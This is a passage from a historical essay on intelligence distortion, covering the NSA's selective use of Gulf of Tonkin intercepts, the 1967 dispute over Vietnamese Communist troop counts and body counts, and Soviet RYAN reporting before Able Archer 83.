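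Perhaps fewer than ten people staffed the agency's crisis centre, working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of the linguists were barely a year or two out of language school. These conditions largely explain a faulty translation on 4 August, but they explain less of what the agency did next.

The NSA sent out its first summary at 21:30 Washington time, two hours before the bombers took off. The agency conceded that the boats in the original warning had apparently not taken part, but suggested that others from a base at Quang Khe had. The only boats known to be stationed there carried no torpedoes. They would have needed to travel at nearly 70 miles an hour, 58% above their top speed, to reach the place where the Maddox first detected them.

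In a summary on 6 August, the agency claimed that its intercepts "demonstrate irrefutably" that North Vietnamese boats had engaged in planned combat. As confirmation of the second attack, it cited an intercept that "Khoai had met the enemy". Khoai was probably the torpedo boat squadron's commander. San Miguel had translated the message as an instruction about what one damaged boat must do *when* it met the enemy, and the North Vietnamese had sent it hours after the fighting was supposed to have ended.

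McNamara found this summary insufficient, and the NSA asked its listening posts for everything they had. The team on the Maddox replied that it had no intercepts showing an attack. On 2 August the Americans had heard the North Vietnamese tracking the ship, naming an enemy and sending attack orders from shore, but they heard no such orders on 4 August. They also intercepted a North Vietnamese review of the week's fighting, which covered 2 August and the American raid of 5 August but no battle in between.

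Hanyok found 122 relevant intercept reports, but the NSA had used only 15 to maintain its official version. He counted 59 about the supposed second attack. The agency's October 1964 chronology had the same selection problem as the example of the twelve reports. It used six of the 59, all of which could suggest hostile intent. The 53 it left out included the reports on the salvage work, evidence that the North Vietnamese had lost track of the destroyers, and orders for North Vietnamese boats to keep away from the destroyers.

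The claim that the agency withheld nearly 90% of the evidence comes from these counts and applies only to the summaries and the chronology. It can't describe what the agency kept from Johnson on the afternoon of 4 August, because the listening posts issued many of their translations two to four days later. But the report that the torpedo boats were under tow existed by that afternoon, and anyone briefing the president then could have used it.

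Some accounts go further and accuse the agency of altering the times of intercepts. The claim appears in the Naval Institute's article and in an October 2005 New York Times report, which History News Network reprints under the title *Robert J. Hanyok*. Hanyok's complaint about the crucial translation is milder in the declassified text of his study, parts of which are blacked out. He writes that the analysts failed to draw attention to the times.

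### A cover-up, or a sincere mistake?

The press reported that Hanyok had found a cover-up. *Researcher says papers falsified* (Shrader, 2005) reports the account of Matthew Aid, the researcher who had requested the study's release, that officers made honest translation mistakes and mid-level officials then falsified documents to hide them. The New York Times reported that Hanyok thought neither Johnson nor the top officials at the NSA and the Pentagon knew of this or approved it.

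In the study itself, Hanyok is more cautious about motive. He calls the selection deliberate but rules out manufactured evidence and collusion at all levels. The officers involved were adamant that they had not bent to the administration's wishes, and he found nothing to contradict them. He thinks they believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever didn't fit. He writes that the question of why they did so "will probably never be answered".

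The concealment theory does explain the sequence well. The original mistake was a guess at Phu Bai about the target of an order, which was forgivable two days after a real attack. By 21:40 that night, Phu Bai had sent facts showing that the guess was wrong. The NSA could have told everyone who had received the warning that the boats were under tow, just as it corrected a mistaken Critic from San Miguel in September. Instead it suggested that other boats were involved. After the air raid, a correction would have meant admitting that the country had gone to war partly because of the agency's error. The agency had reason to avoid that admission even without an order from the White House.

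But people who sincerely believed in the attack might have written much the same summaries. The best evidence that they had doubts comes from Lieutenant Colonel Delmar Lang, who compiled the October chronology. He later recalled that he and his colleagues "had some reservations at the time" about whether the attack had occurred. If he remembered correctly, he compiled a one-sided record of an event he wasn't sure about. I don't think we can tell from the surviving papers whether he was protecting the agency or just deferring to the official line.

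### Giles's rebuttal and Hanyok's reply

The study stayed secret for almost five years. According to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005), Aid requested it in April 2004 and took the story to the New York Times when he learned that senior officials were trying to block it. The Times reported that the officials feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence on Iraq. An NSA spokesman denied any delay, saying the agency had waited so that it could publish Hanyok's source material as well. The NSA released the study on 1 December 2005 with more than 140 other documents.

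Four days later, Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy and records, completed a rebuttal, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (NSA, 2005). He agreed that there had been no second attack but denied that the agency had skewed or withheld anything. Hanyok answered him on seven points in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), which the public did not see until 2015.

Giles argued that the NSA was in no position to contradict eyewitnesses, and that its analysts had struggled to reconcile their intercepts with what the ships reported. Hanyok replied that the eyewitnesses contradicted each other, and that the intercepts had lent credibility to the ones who reported an attack. He said the analysts had actually struggled with Phu Bai's report that the boats were under tow, and had answered it with speculation. I think Hanyok is right. Even if deferring to witnesses was a reason for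 the NSA to stay silent, it didn't justify inventing a force from Quang Khe.

Giles also thought that the agency had signalled its doubts by calling only the 2 August fight the "actual attack" in its 6 August summary. Hanyok quoted the whole sentence, in which "actual" distinguishes the attack from the threats that came before it. Elsewhere in the same summary, the agency wrote of "actual" North Vietnamese involvement on 4 August, so its use of the word does not show that it doubted the events of that day.

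Giles and Hanyok also disagreed about why some papers are missing. The original Vietnamese text of the crucial translation and San Miguel's full translation are no longer in the archives. Giles suggested that the NSA had destroyed them routinely, as its rules allowed for raw intercepts, or had passed them to the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hanyok answered that the missing items were numbered reports, which the NSA kept, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency's director had located the original intercepts in an NSA store in December 1967. This makes routine disposal unlikely, but it doesn't show that anyone removed the papers on purpose.

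Giles had a stronger case on the October chronology. He described it as an internal history, and it went to only ten recipients, all involved in intercept work. But "internal history" is a poor description, because Hanyok presented a memo from August 1964 that proposed it as a joint review with the Defense Intelligence Agency. The NSA also later used the chronology to answer congressional investigators, so it did mislead people. It could not have misled Johnson when he ordered the raid, because it did not exist until ten weeks later.

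The main dispute was whether the NSA had denied leaders the full story. Giles wrote that it had distributed all its intercepts to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others, and that even the uncertainty about "comrades" had reached Johnson. He added that the NSA's deputy director had told a Senate aide in 1972 that the message might refer to 2 August. Hanyok reasonably dismissed the 1972 evidence because his charge concerned 1964. He also pointed out that Johnson, by his own account, had heard from experts that "two comrades" could mean two boats, which is wrong. His answer on distribution was weaker. Giles cited no documents for his claim, but Hanyok himself believed that San Miguel's reports were probably circulating in Washington that afternoon. It seems that officials could have found much of the contrary evidence in the traffic, and that the NSA left it out of the summaries they were likely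 to read.

Giles quoted McNamara as telling senators in 1968 that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor" in the raid. Hanyok checked the transcript and found that a friendly senator, Stuart Symington, had said those words and McNamara had only agreed. But McNamara had said just beforehand that he would have reached the same conclusions without the intercepts, so the misquotation matters less than Hanyok suggests. The timeline is better evidence of the intercepts' role. Johnson had approved the raid before the NSA issued its translation, so the translation can't have been his original reason. But by four o'clock McNamara and Sharp were waiting for proof, and the translation ended their wait.

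### What Johnson and McNamara knew

McNamara knew about the doubts, since he asked Sharp whether there had been an attack at all. Johnson knew something about them too. According to the NSA's 1995 history, the White House was looking at Herrick's message soon after lunch. In his memoirs, Johnson recalled the discussion of "comrades". Neither the 1995 history nor Hanyok's study records anyone telling him that the boats in the original warning were under tow.

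Other doubters did not speak up. Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, said later that his people knew they were getting "bum dope" from the fleet but had been told to give only the facts, without comment on the evidence. He added that Johnson was volatile and "did not like to deal with uncertainties". Such recollections are somewhat less reliable because officials have an interest in remembering that they saw through a famous mistake.

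Johnson was better informed about why North Vietnam might attack. On 3 August McNamara told him that the commando raids undoubtedly had a bearing on the first attack. The next day John McCone, the CIA's director, told him that the North Vietnamese were "reacting defensively" to raids on their islands. Congress did not get this explanation. On 6 August McNamara assured senators that the navy had played no part in any South Vietnamese actions and was not aware of any, "if there were any". The Naval Institute's article treats this as deliberate deception, and the recording of McNamara's conversation with Johnson strongly supports that view.

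The 1995 history nevertheless clears the White House of "dissembling" about the second attack, on the grounds that Johnson trusted intercepts and was sure he was right. That may be true of the evening of 4 August. But Hanyok writes that within days Johnson was saying the sailors "were just shooting at flying fish", a remark the 1995 history dates to years later.

Johnson had prepared for a confrontation. By June 1964 his officials had drafted a resolution for Congress, and the Pentagon had chosen more than ninety targets in North Vietnam. He had set the resolution aside because he wanted to look moderate before the November election. But his hawkish Republican opponent, Barry Goldwater, would have gained if Johnson had seemed weak after a second attack. On this evidence, Johnson's advisers did not need to persuade him to act, though a fuller briefing might still have stopped him.

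Still, Johnson did not order a strike after every reported attack. He had not retaliated for the real attack on 2 August. On 18 September, two more destroyers reported hostile boats in the Gulf and fired almost 300 rounds at them. The Joint Chiefs prepared another raid, but a search the next morning found no wreckage or oil, and Johnson did not retaliate.

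## Who decided how many enemy troops were in South Vietnam?

In 1967 the American military command in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), disagreed with the CIA about the size of the enemy. MACV refused to accept a total above about 300,000, while many CIA analysts thought it was closer to half a million. The CIA's director conceded most points to MACV, and that November the intelligence agencies issued a national estimate that described a smaller, declining enemy force. At the end of January 1968, enemy forces attacked cities all over South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

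Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* gives a detailed account from inside the agency. He had drafted estimates on Vietnam and plainly sides with the analysts, though he was posted abroad during this dispute.

### Why the total mattered

The war had no front line, so officials judged its progress by numbers. General William Westmoreland, who led MACV, hoped to win by attrition, killing or capturing enemy troops faster than the enemy could replace them. His staff predicted that they would soon reach this "crossover point". To work out how close they were, they needed an order of battle, the official count of the enemy's units and strength.

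The total also affected how analysts read other figures. Anyone who compared the enemy's desertions and reported deaths with MACV's count had to wonder how long the enemy could keep fighting. A CIA review of *Who the Hell Are We Fighting?*, a biography of the analyst Sam Adams, points out that the same desertions looked manageable for a force two or three times as large.

Adams started investigating the count in 1966, using documents that American troops had captured from the Viet Cong, the Communist insurgents in the South. In Phu Yen province, the CIA had estimated 1,400 Communists, but the Viet Cong's records listed 11,000. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21*, he circulated a memo that August arguing that the national count could be too low by as many as 200,000.

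Adams also found that nobody had checked the old figures. In *Comments on the Current Drafts of the Introductory Note and Text* (1967), a memo for the record, he complained that American intelligence had done no research on the number of guerrillas and militia between early 1962 and September 1966. George Allen, a CIA officer whose team had produced the 1962 figure of about 100,000, called it a "guesstimate". By 1967 MACV was listing 112,760 irregulars, a figure that had not changed for a year and a half.

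Ford shows that many others agreed with Adams, who later presented himself as a lone voice. Adams's boss George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, advised in January 1967 that MACV's total should perhaps be doubled. In May Carver drafted a paper for the State Department that put the total at around 500,000. Some officers at MACV agreed. Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran its order-of-battle section, told Allen that he personally shared the 500,000 estimate but had to stay within 300,000 because that was the command's position.

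### The agreement in Saigon

Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted the agencies to settle on one figure. In June he told them that this was "the most important disagreement about the war" and that they had to resolve it. When they couldn't, he sent Carver to Saigon in September with a team that included Adams.

On 10 September Carver cabled Helms that MACV was stonewalling, "obviously under orders", and would accept nothing higher than 298,000. He concluded that Westmoreland had in effect ordered a ceiling of 300,000. The next day Robert Komer, who ran the civilian side of the war effort in Saigon and was close to President Johnson, lectured Carver for an hour on the need to protect the image of progress. Komer said that putting a number on the irregulars would produce "a politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

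On 20 August, Westmoreland's deputy, General Creighton Abrams, had already reported that counting the militia would raise the estimate of enemy strength to between 420,000 and 431,000, compared with the roughly 299,000 given to the press. He wanted the militia left out of the coming estimate altogether, because reporters would draw "an erroneous and gloomy conclusion" from the increase. The problem he described was press coverage, though he may well have also believed that the militia had little military value, since he called the conclusion erroneous.

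After three days of argument, Carver gave in. The 14 September agreement set the military total at 249,000 and the number of political cadres (the Communist officials who governed and recruited in the villages) at 85,000. It gave no figure for militia and similar groups. Carver then asked Helms to thank MACV's intelligence staff for their "invaluable contributions".

Participants disagree about whether Helms ordered this. Komer and Adams said he did, and Adams remembered a cable on the third day that left the team no choice. Carver denied receiving any order and said he had himself proposed the deal to Westmoreland and then told Helms. Helms did not remember such a cable, but said Carver already knew his view that they needed agreed figures and that it "didn't mean a damn" which ones.

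I doubt the cable made much difference. Carver had instructions to come back with an agreement, and the officers he was negotiating with had instructions not to go above 300,000, so they could only settle on MACV's number.

Helms had other reasons to avoid a fight. He was already at odds with the military and the White House over bombing, which his analysts considered largely ineffective. Ford thinks he may also have wanted to protect the CIA's credibility, and his own access to policymakers, by keeping the agency away from figures that other officials thought extreme. That is a defensible way to run an agency, but it meant that the published estimate of enemy strength depended partly on how many disputes Helms was willing to take on at once.

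### How the total fell without anyone changing a report

On 13 November 1967, the agencies issued the estimate as SNIE 14.3-67, *Capabilities of the Vietnamese Communists for Fighting in South Vietnam*. The table compares its figures with earlier ones from MACV and the CIA. MACV's figures come from *The 'Order of Battle' Problem* (1968), a memo Carver wrote for Helms after Tet. The CIA's come from *The Vietnam Situation* (1967), a CIA document dated 23 May.

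| Category | MACV's old count | CIA, May 1967 | National estimate, November 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular troops | 116,552 | 115,000 | 118,000 |
| Support troops | 25,753 | 75,000–100,000 | at least 35,000–40,000 |
| Guerrillas | 112,760, including militia | 200,000, including militia | 70,000–90,000 |
| Part-time militia | counted with guerrillas | counted with guerrillas | no figure |
| Political cadres | 39,175 | 80,000 | 75,000–85,000, outside the total |
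| **Total** | **294,240** | **about 500,000** | **at least 223,000–248,000** |

The two sides in the dispute estimated almost the same number of regular troops, the full-time soldiers of the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese army, but disagreed about how to count everyone else.

MACV's old total included militia and cadres, but the total in the November estimate left them out, so they have to be added back before the two can be compared. Adding the cadres to the November figures gives between 298,000 and 333,000. The agencies printed no current number for the militia, but according to Adams's memo, MACV had put them at about 120,000 in a draft study that September. Including them brings the total to between 418,000 and 453,000.

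By the old definition, the count had risen by at least 40% because analysts had better evidence. This did not mean that the enemy had grown, only that earlier counts had missed people. But the new total left out two groups that the old one had included, which was enough to make it at least 46,000 lower without anyone altering a report from the field.

An agency can change a definition honestly if it recalculates the old figures to match, so that readers can see the real trend. The November estimate's drafters wrote that they had not tried to reconstruct past enemy strength, because the data were too poor, yet they concluded on the same page that it had declined over the past year. MACV went further and announced that the total had dropped from 285,000 to 242,000. A CIA officer called MACV's draft statement "one of the greatest snow jobs since Potemkin constructed his village".

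The estimate's drafters admitted in paragraph 37 that the whole Communist organisation was "of course considerably greater" than the military figure. But a busy official would have seen the conclusions at the front, which gave numbers for regulars and guerrillas and described both as declining.

Ford makes the drop look bigger than it was by comparing a 1966 total of 285,000 to 305,000 with a new total of at most 208,000 that leaves out support troops. The 1966 estimate, *NIE 14.3-66*, gives a total of 260,000 to 280,000 in its conclusions, and the comparable figure for 1967 is the 223,000 to 248,000 in the table. The drop was therefore between 12,000 and 57,000, not close to 100,000.

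### The numbers that changed for other reasons

Redefinition doesn't explain the whole reduction. Both sides agreed that support troops belonged in the military total, but Adams recorded their estimated number falling across successive drafts, from 75,000–100,000 to 50,000–75,000 and then to 40,000–60,000. The next version gave "at least 35–40,000" with a remark that the true number could be considerably higher, but someone then deleted the remark.

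Adams thought the evidence could support perhaps double the final figure. He wrote that the phrase "at least" made the wording technically accurate, because it covers any larger number, but he accused the drafters of using it to obscure tens of thousands of possible soldiers.

The guerrilla figure was more debatable. Captured documents from early 1966 gave the Viet Cong 170,000 to 180,000 guerrillas. The estimate's drafters thought this was exaggerated, because the Communists sometimes listed other groups as guerrillas and their low-level reporting was unreliable. The drafters also thought casualties and transfers to the regular forces had reduced the number since then. They settled on 70,000 to 90,000.

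Adams checked this against population figures. If there had been 170,000 guerrillas in early 1966, their number must have fallen by 47% to 59% to reach the new range. But South Vietnamese figures showed the population under Viet Cong control had shrunk by only 31% over about the same period, and he saw little sign that the Viet Cong had become worse at recruiting from it. He wanted the top of the range raised to at least 120,000.

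His argument is reasonable but doesn't settle the matter. Guerrillas die faster than villagers do, so their number could fall faster than the population that supplied them. He also cited a captured lesson plan that mentioned 150,000 guerrillas, but by his own account it was full of propaganda. An honest estimate from such evidence would probably have been a wide range, but the agencies printed a narrow, low one.

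### What the Tet Offensive showed

Westmoreland told the National Press Club on 21 November that the enemy's strength was steadily declining and that he was "absolutely certain" the enemy was losing. The Tet Offensive began ten weeks later. Many people have taken it as proof that Adams was right. Curlee calls the dispute the classic case of direct manipulation and writes that the scale of the attack exposed the suppressed numbers.

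The offensive did expose an undercount, but mainly of regular troops, the category on which the CIA and MACV had agreed in May. In *The Probable Strength of the Viet Cong Main and Local and North Vietnamese Forces*, a review of the position on the day the attacks began, the CIA concluded that there were probably well over 160,000 regular troops in the South, compared with about 115,000 in the order of battle. According to Carver's memo, 22,000 of the missing troops belonged to units that had arrived since November, so the estimate could not have included them. Adams deserves some credit here too, since he had warned on 9 November that MACV was leaving out many small local units.

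The low count was not the main reason for the surprise. On 8 December the CIA's Saigon station reported that captured documents called for all-out attacks across the country and that the war was probably nearing a turning point. Carver sent the report to Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, with a note that it was not the agency's considered view. The low estimate made such warnings easier to dismiss, because an enemy in decline seemed unlikely to attack on that scale. But an accurate count would not have shown when or where the attack was coming.

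Carver drew the opposite lesson from Tet. He argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the offensive showed that it was weaker than Adams had estimated, and that the September figures were about right. This is weak evidence, because heavy losses in the offensive could also explain the failure. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his own memo of March 1968, in which he told Helms that the enemy had numbered between 515,000 and 600,000 before Tet.

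Carver conceded in the same memo, though, that the higher figures mostly represented people whom earlier counts had missed, and that most parts of the Communist organisation, apart from the main combat units, had shrunk since 1966. So MACV was partly right that the enemy was getting weaker, even though its count was far too low.

### Suppression, or a dispute over who counts as a fighter?

Adams filed a complaint with the CIA's inspector general in 1968, resigned in 1973 and published his charges in *Harper's* magazine in 1975. He then worked as a paid consultant on a CBS documentary, *The Uncounted Enemy: A Vietnam Deception*, broadcast in January 1982. It alleged a conspiracy at the top of American military intelligence to suppress and alter information about the enemy in the year before Tet. Westmoreland sued CBS for $120 million.

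His side argued that MACV had simply declined to count people who weren't soldiers. The political scientist James Wirtz also questioned the charge of deliberate deception in his 1991 article *Intelligence to Please?*. There is a respectable case for excluding the militia. According to the November estimate, the self-defence forces included people of all ages and many women, served part-time, stayed near home and were mostly unarmed. A commander planning for enemy offensives gains little from a total that counts them the same as North Vietnamese infantry.

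R. Jack Smith, who ran analysis at the CIA in 1967, defended the compromise for a related reason. He thought it would have been "intellectually dishonest" to insist on a higher figure based on "spongy" evidence. He was right that the evidence was uncertain, and the CIA's professional estimators never accepted Adams's highest numbers either. But weak evidence was a reason to print a rough figure with a warning, as the agencies had done in other categories. Because they left the militia figure blank, anyone adding up the column would count the militia as zero.

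Militia left out of the order of battle could still harm allied troops, for example by laying booby traps. The estimate's drafters accepted that the militia caused allied casualties, and Carver told the Pentagon after the September agreement that the Viet Cong quite often gave irregulars combat tasks.

I think Westmoreland's side had a decent argument for its definition of enemy troops, but the evidence suggests that it chose the ceiling first. MACV's officers defended 300,000 before anyone had agreed which groups to leave out. Komer and Abrams both objected that a higher total would look bad. According to Allen, Colonel Daniel Graham, who argued MACV's case in Saigon, admitted years later that "of course" he hadn't believed the figure and had defended it because it was the command's position. Allen was on the other side of the dispute, so his memory of a private admission needs some support.

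At the trial, Hawkins and General Joseph McChristian, Westmoreland's intelligence chief until the summer of 1967, both testified that the 300,000 limit was an artificial position dictated by politics and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. McChristian also said that when he brought Westmoreland a cable with higher figures in May 1967, Westmoreland called it a political bombshell and kept it. Westmoreland denied suppressing anything and said he had wanted to correct the figures before sending them on.

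Westmoreland dropped the suit in February 1985, days after Hawkins testified and shortly before the case would have gone to the jury. CBS paid him nothing and did not retract the programme. In a joint statement, CBS said it had never meant to claim he was unpatriotic or disloyal in performing his duties "as he saw them". Both sides claimed victory, and no court ruled on whether the documentary was true.

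The trial's lasting result was its evidence. Moïse, a historian of the war who has written a book on Tet, notes that the trial brought out a huge amount of material on American intelligence and the Communist forces. Much of it supports the charge of political pressure on the count. It gives less support to the charge of "conspiracy". CBS's own internal inquiry had already found that the programme did not prove one.

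One weakness of the conspiracy theory is that so many people knew about the dispute. McNamara distrusted MACV's figures enough to ask the CIA for its own in April 1967. Rostow warned Johnson that the press might seize on the earlier underestimate. The day after the November estimate went out, Helms told Johnson he had considered not publishing it because its figures were so sensitive. The president therefore knew that the count was contested, while the public and most of Congress had the least chance of finding out. This fits Rovner's view that leaders put pressure on intelligence when they need it to sell a policy.

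Johnson did receive some slanted material. In September 1967 Rostow asked the CIA for a list of only the positive developments in the war. Allen's office refused, but another part of the agency wrote it, and Helms attached a note protesting that the list was not a true picture. According to Allen, Rostow removed the note before giving the list to the president.

### The body count

The attrition calculation also depended on the number of enemy dead. After a fight, the unit on the ground reported how many bodies it had found, and each headquarters above it added the reports together. Soldiers often couldn't count the dead, because the enemy carried many of them away, searching a battlefield could get men killed, and aircraft and artillery hit people whom no American ever reached. Officers filled the gaps by guessing, sometimes from blood trails. Because many guerrillas wore ordinary clothes,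 a unit could easily report a dead farmer as a guerrilla.

Nobody independent checked these figures, and the officers who supplied them had a stake in the result. A battalion commander usually had about six months to prove himself. His troops seldom held territory for long, so his superiors judged him by his unit's kills. Some units kept scoreboards or rewarded high counts with extra leave.

In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who had served in Vietnam, sent questionnaires about the system to 173 army generals who had held command there. About two-thirds replied. In *The War Managers* (1977) he reported that 61% considered the body count often inflated. One respondent blamed McNamara and Westmoreland's intense interest in it.

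The generals had some reason to disown an unpopular statistic once the war was going badly. But many of them had earned promotion under this system, so calling its figures inflated did not flatter them. The survey can't be used to determine how large the inflation was, because it measured the generals' opinions and not the number of dead.

Between December 1968 and May 1969, in a Mekong Delta operation called Speedy Express, the 9th Infantry Division claimed 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. The division said that many guerrillas were unarmed and that helicopters had killed others in places where troops could not recover their weapons. The army's inspector general later estimated that between 5,000 and 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians. By then the division's commander, Julian Ewell, who was known for demanding high counts, had received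 a larger command and a promotion.

Rewarding high body counts made the counts less reliable. A commander could raise his count by fighting better, but it was much easier to round up an estimate, count the same bodies twice or include civilians. An honest commander who reported ten dead then looked worse than a neighbour who had killed ten and reported thirty. If their superiors promoted the neighbour, the army gradually filled its senior posts with people who inflated their counts, even if nobody became less honest. Worst of all, the pressure gave soldiers a reason to shoot people they might otherwise have left alone.

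In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily people rely on a number to make decisions, the more others will distort both the number and the activity it was supposed to measure. In Vietnam, a high body count might once have indicated that a unit was fighting effectively, but after careers began to depend on it, it mostly reflected how much the commander wanted a high count.

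The inflated death counts and the low order-of-battle estimate also compounded each other. Suppose an enemy has 500,000 people and loses 60,000 in a year, or 12%. If the official estimate is 300,000 and units report 90,000 dead, the loss appears to be 30%, and the enemy seems to be a few years from collapse. Either error alone would have made it look weaker than it was.

MACV also made the error of leaving militia out of its count of enemy strength while still subtracting their deaths from it. The November estimate acknowledged that some of the military losses were people outside the military total. After Tet, Carver complained to Helms that MACV was deducting every reported death from its narrower count. MACV had just added about 20,000 North Vietnamese soldiers it had previously missed, yet its total fell by about 21,000.

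## Did Soviet intelligence reports in 1983 make Moscow fear a Western first strike?

In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear strike. Some of the officers thought such a strike was far-fetched, but they sent in alarming reports anyway. Some historians believe that these kinds of reports helped bring the world close to nuclear war in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Others think Soviet leaders hardly noticed the exercise.

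Much of the inside story comes from Oleg Gordievsky, who worked in London as an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, and secretly reported to the British. He defected in 1985 and later published some of the KGB's instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. The fullest official study is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote in 1990 and the US government declassified in 2015. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials, and it recommended that the government interview Soviet officials as well.

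### What Moscow asked for

In the spring of 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He made warning of a nuclear attack the service's top priority. The effort became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

Stalin's mistake in 1941 helps explain the order. The historian Simon Miles points out in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the top Soviet commanders of the 1980s had come of age during the Second World War and had seen what a surprise attack could do. Soviet planners also worried about the Pershing II missiles that the United States was due to start placing in West Germany in late 1983. They calculated that these would cut their warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The missile's range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow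 from its planned sites, but Soviet-bloc sources put it at 2,500.

Andropov set up a special KGB institute and gave it until November 1981 to produce the first instructions, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers abroad thought the instructions were badly conceived because they were rushed. In the United States, officers had to look for signs that included movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and of fine jewellery and rare paintings. A list from November 1984, which Miles cites from East German secret police files, adds unusually full car parks, officials abruptly leaving dinners at the same time, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums closing to move their collections.

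A government preparing for nuclear war might well do any of these things. But most of them also happen in peacetime, so an officer who looks for them every week will keep finding them.

In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent London and other stations in NATO countries a "Permanent Operational Assignment" to uncover NATO's preparations for a nuclear attack. The KGB estimated that only seven to ten days would pass between a preliminary Western decision to attack and the strike. Stations had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

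That last rule could have corrected the bias, because officers at headquarters who regularly receive reports of nothing unusual can weigh them against the alarming ones. Similarly, a leader can reason better about four reports if he knows that his agencies collected twelve. But the London station often failed to send its fortnightly reports, and Moscow had to keep reminding it.

### How sceptical officers produced alarming reports

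The instructions treated the threat as established. In June 1983 headquarters told the London station that the American administration "is continuing its preparations for nuclear war". An officer who reported seeing no such preparations would have contradicted his superiors on their most important subject. Gordievsky wrote that KGB stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it.

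None of the London officers who worked on RYAN believed an attack was close. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demand.

The advisory board gives two examples from March 1984. The London station learned from a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an American base in England. It sent the story to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used in over three years. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. KGB field reports customarily did not identify specific sources, so headquarters could not easily tell a newspaper story from a report from a spy inside NATO.

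The London station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on its list. Headquarters praised this report as especially interesting. Headquarters also sometimes encouraged the station by sending it information from elsewhere. One such item was a NATO document about improving communications in a crisis, which headquarters called another "significant sign" of preparations for a sudden attack. London's officers learned which reports pleased Moscow and received new evidence for a threat they doubted. Their next reports added to the evidence headquarters was collecting.

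Pillar's point about the thick file applies here, since a leader who keeps asking about an attack will get a thick file on it. Under RYAN, officers were also asked to collect evidence that had little value. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an officer can find a blood drive in 95% of peacetime months and in every month before an attack. Finding one then raises the odds of an attack by only about 5%. Ten such signs, if independent, would raise odds of 1:1,000 to about 1:600. If headquarters wrongly treated each sign as twice as likely before an attack as in peacetime, it would conclude from the same ten that an attack was slightly more likely than not.

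The Americans may have supplied some of the alarming material themselves. The FBI told the board that American agencies had sometimes passed the Soviets, through double agents, military information that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive strike.

Most of the detailed examples from London date from early 1984, after Able Archer, so they can't have influenced how Moscow saw the exercise. The two officers' complaint is evidence that the station was already sending alarmist reports in 1983, but not that anyone at the top acted on them. The reports also didn't create the original fear, since Andropov had announced the threat before asking his officers to look for it.

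### A computer that measured the danger

The KGB also used a computer model to judge how dangerous the situation was. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. Military and economic specialists supplied its database of 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency contributed classified figures on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves.

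The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, but wanted a score of 70 to leave a margin. If the score fell below 40, which they regarded as the critical threshold, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score was 45. The KGB reportedly sent results to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, once a month.

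KGB analysts believed that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. They therefore measured relative strength and treated the result as a warning, but they could not use the model to test this belief. American economic growth could look like a move towards war. If American power had grown by an eighth while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would have fallen from 45 to 40, even if nobody in Washington had considered an attack.

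Relative strength is also a poor guide to whether an attack would make sense. The board cites American simulations suggesting that, after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could still have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed for its war aims. Around 1,500 nuclear warheads would surely have deterred most presidents, though they might not have reassured a Soviet general whose war aims required many more.

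The model may have appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers. Its figures depended on the KGB's own choice of factors, weights and thresholds, so they were less objective than they looked. The board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo. It found no evidence that the leadership had tied any war plans to the score, although one passage, whose source is blacked out, claims that the Soviet Union would have attacked within weeks if its score had fallen below 40.

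Miles argues that RYAN could not have given any warning in 1983. He describes it as a project at a KGB research institute on using computers to process intelligence. In October 1983 the KGB's foreign intelligence chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". The services did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time".

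Miles has strong evidence about the computer that was supposed to detect an attack from these indicators. He has less evidence about the older model of relative strength, which may have been a separate program under the same name. Officers in London could also send Moscow a telegram about blood donors even if the computer system was unfinished.

### Able Archer 83

The autumn of 1983 was already tense. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In late October the United States invaded Grenada. Able Archer, the last part of a long series of NATO exercises, ran from 7 to 11 November.

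In the fictional scenario, as Miles retells it in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), war started in Yemen and spread, and Soviet forces took Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. They then crossed into West Germany and used chemical weapons. NATO responded with a few nuclear strikes, then launched an all-out attack when these did not stop the advance.

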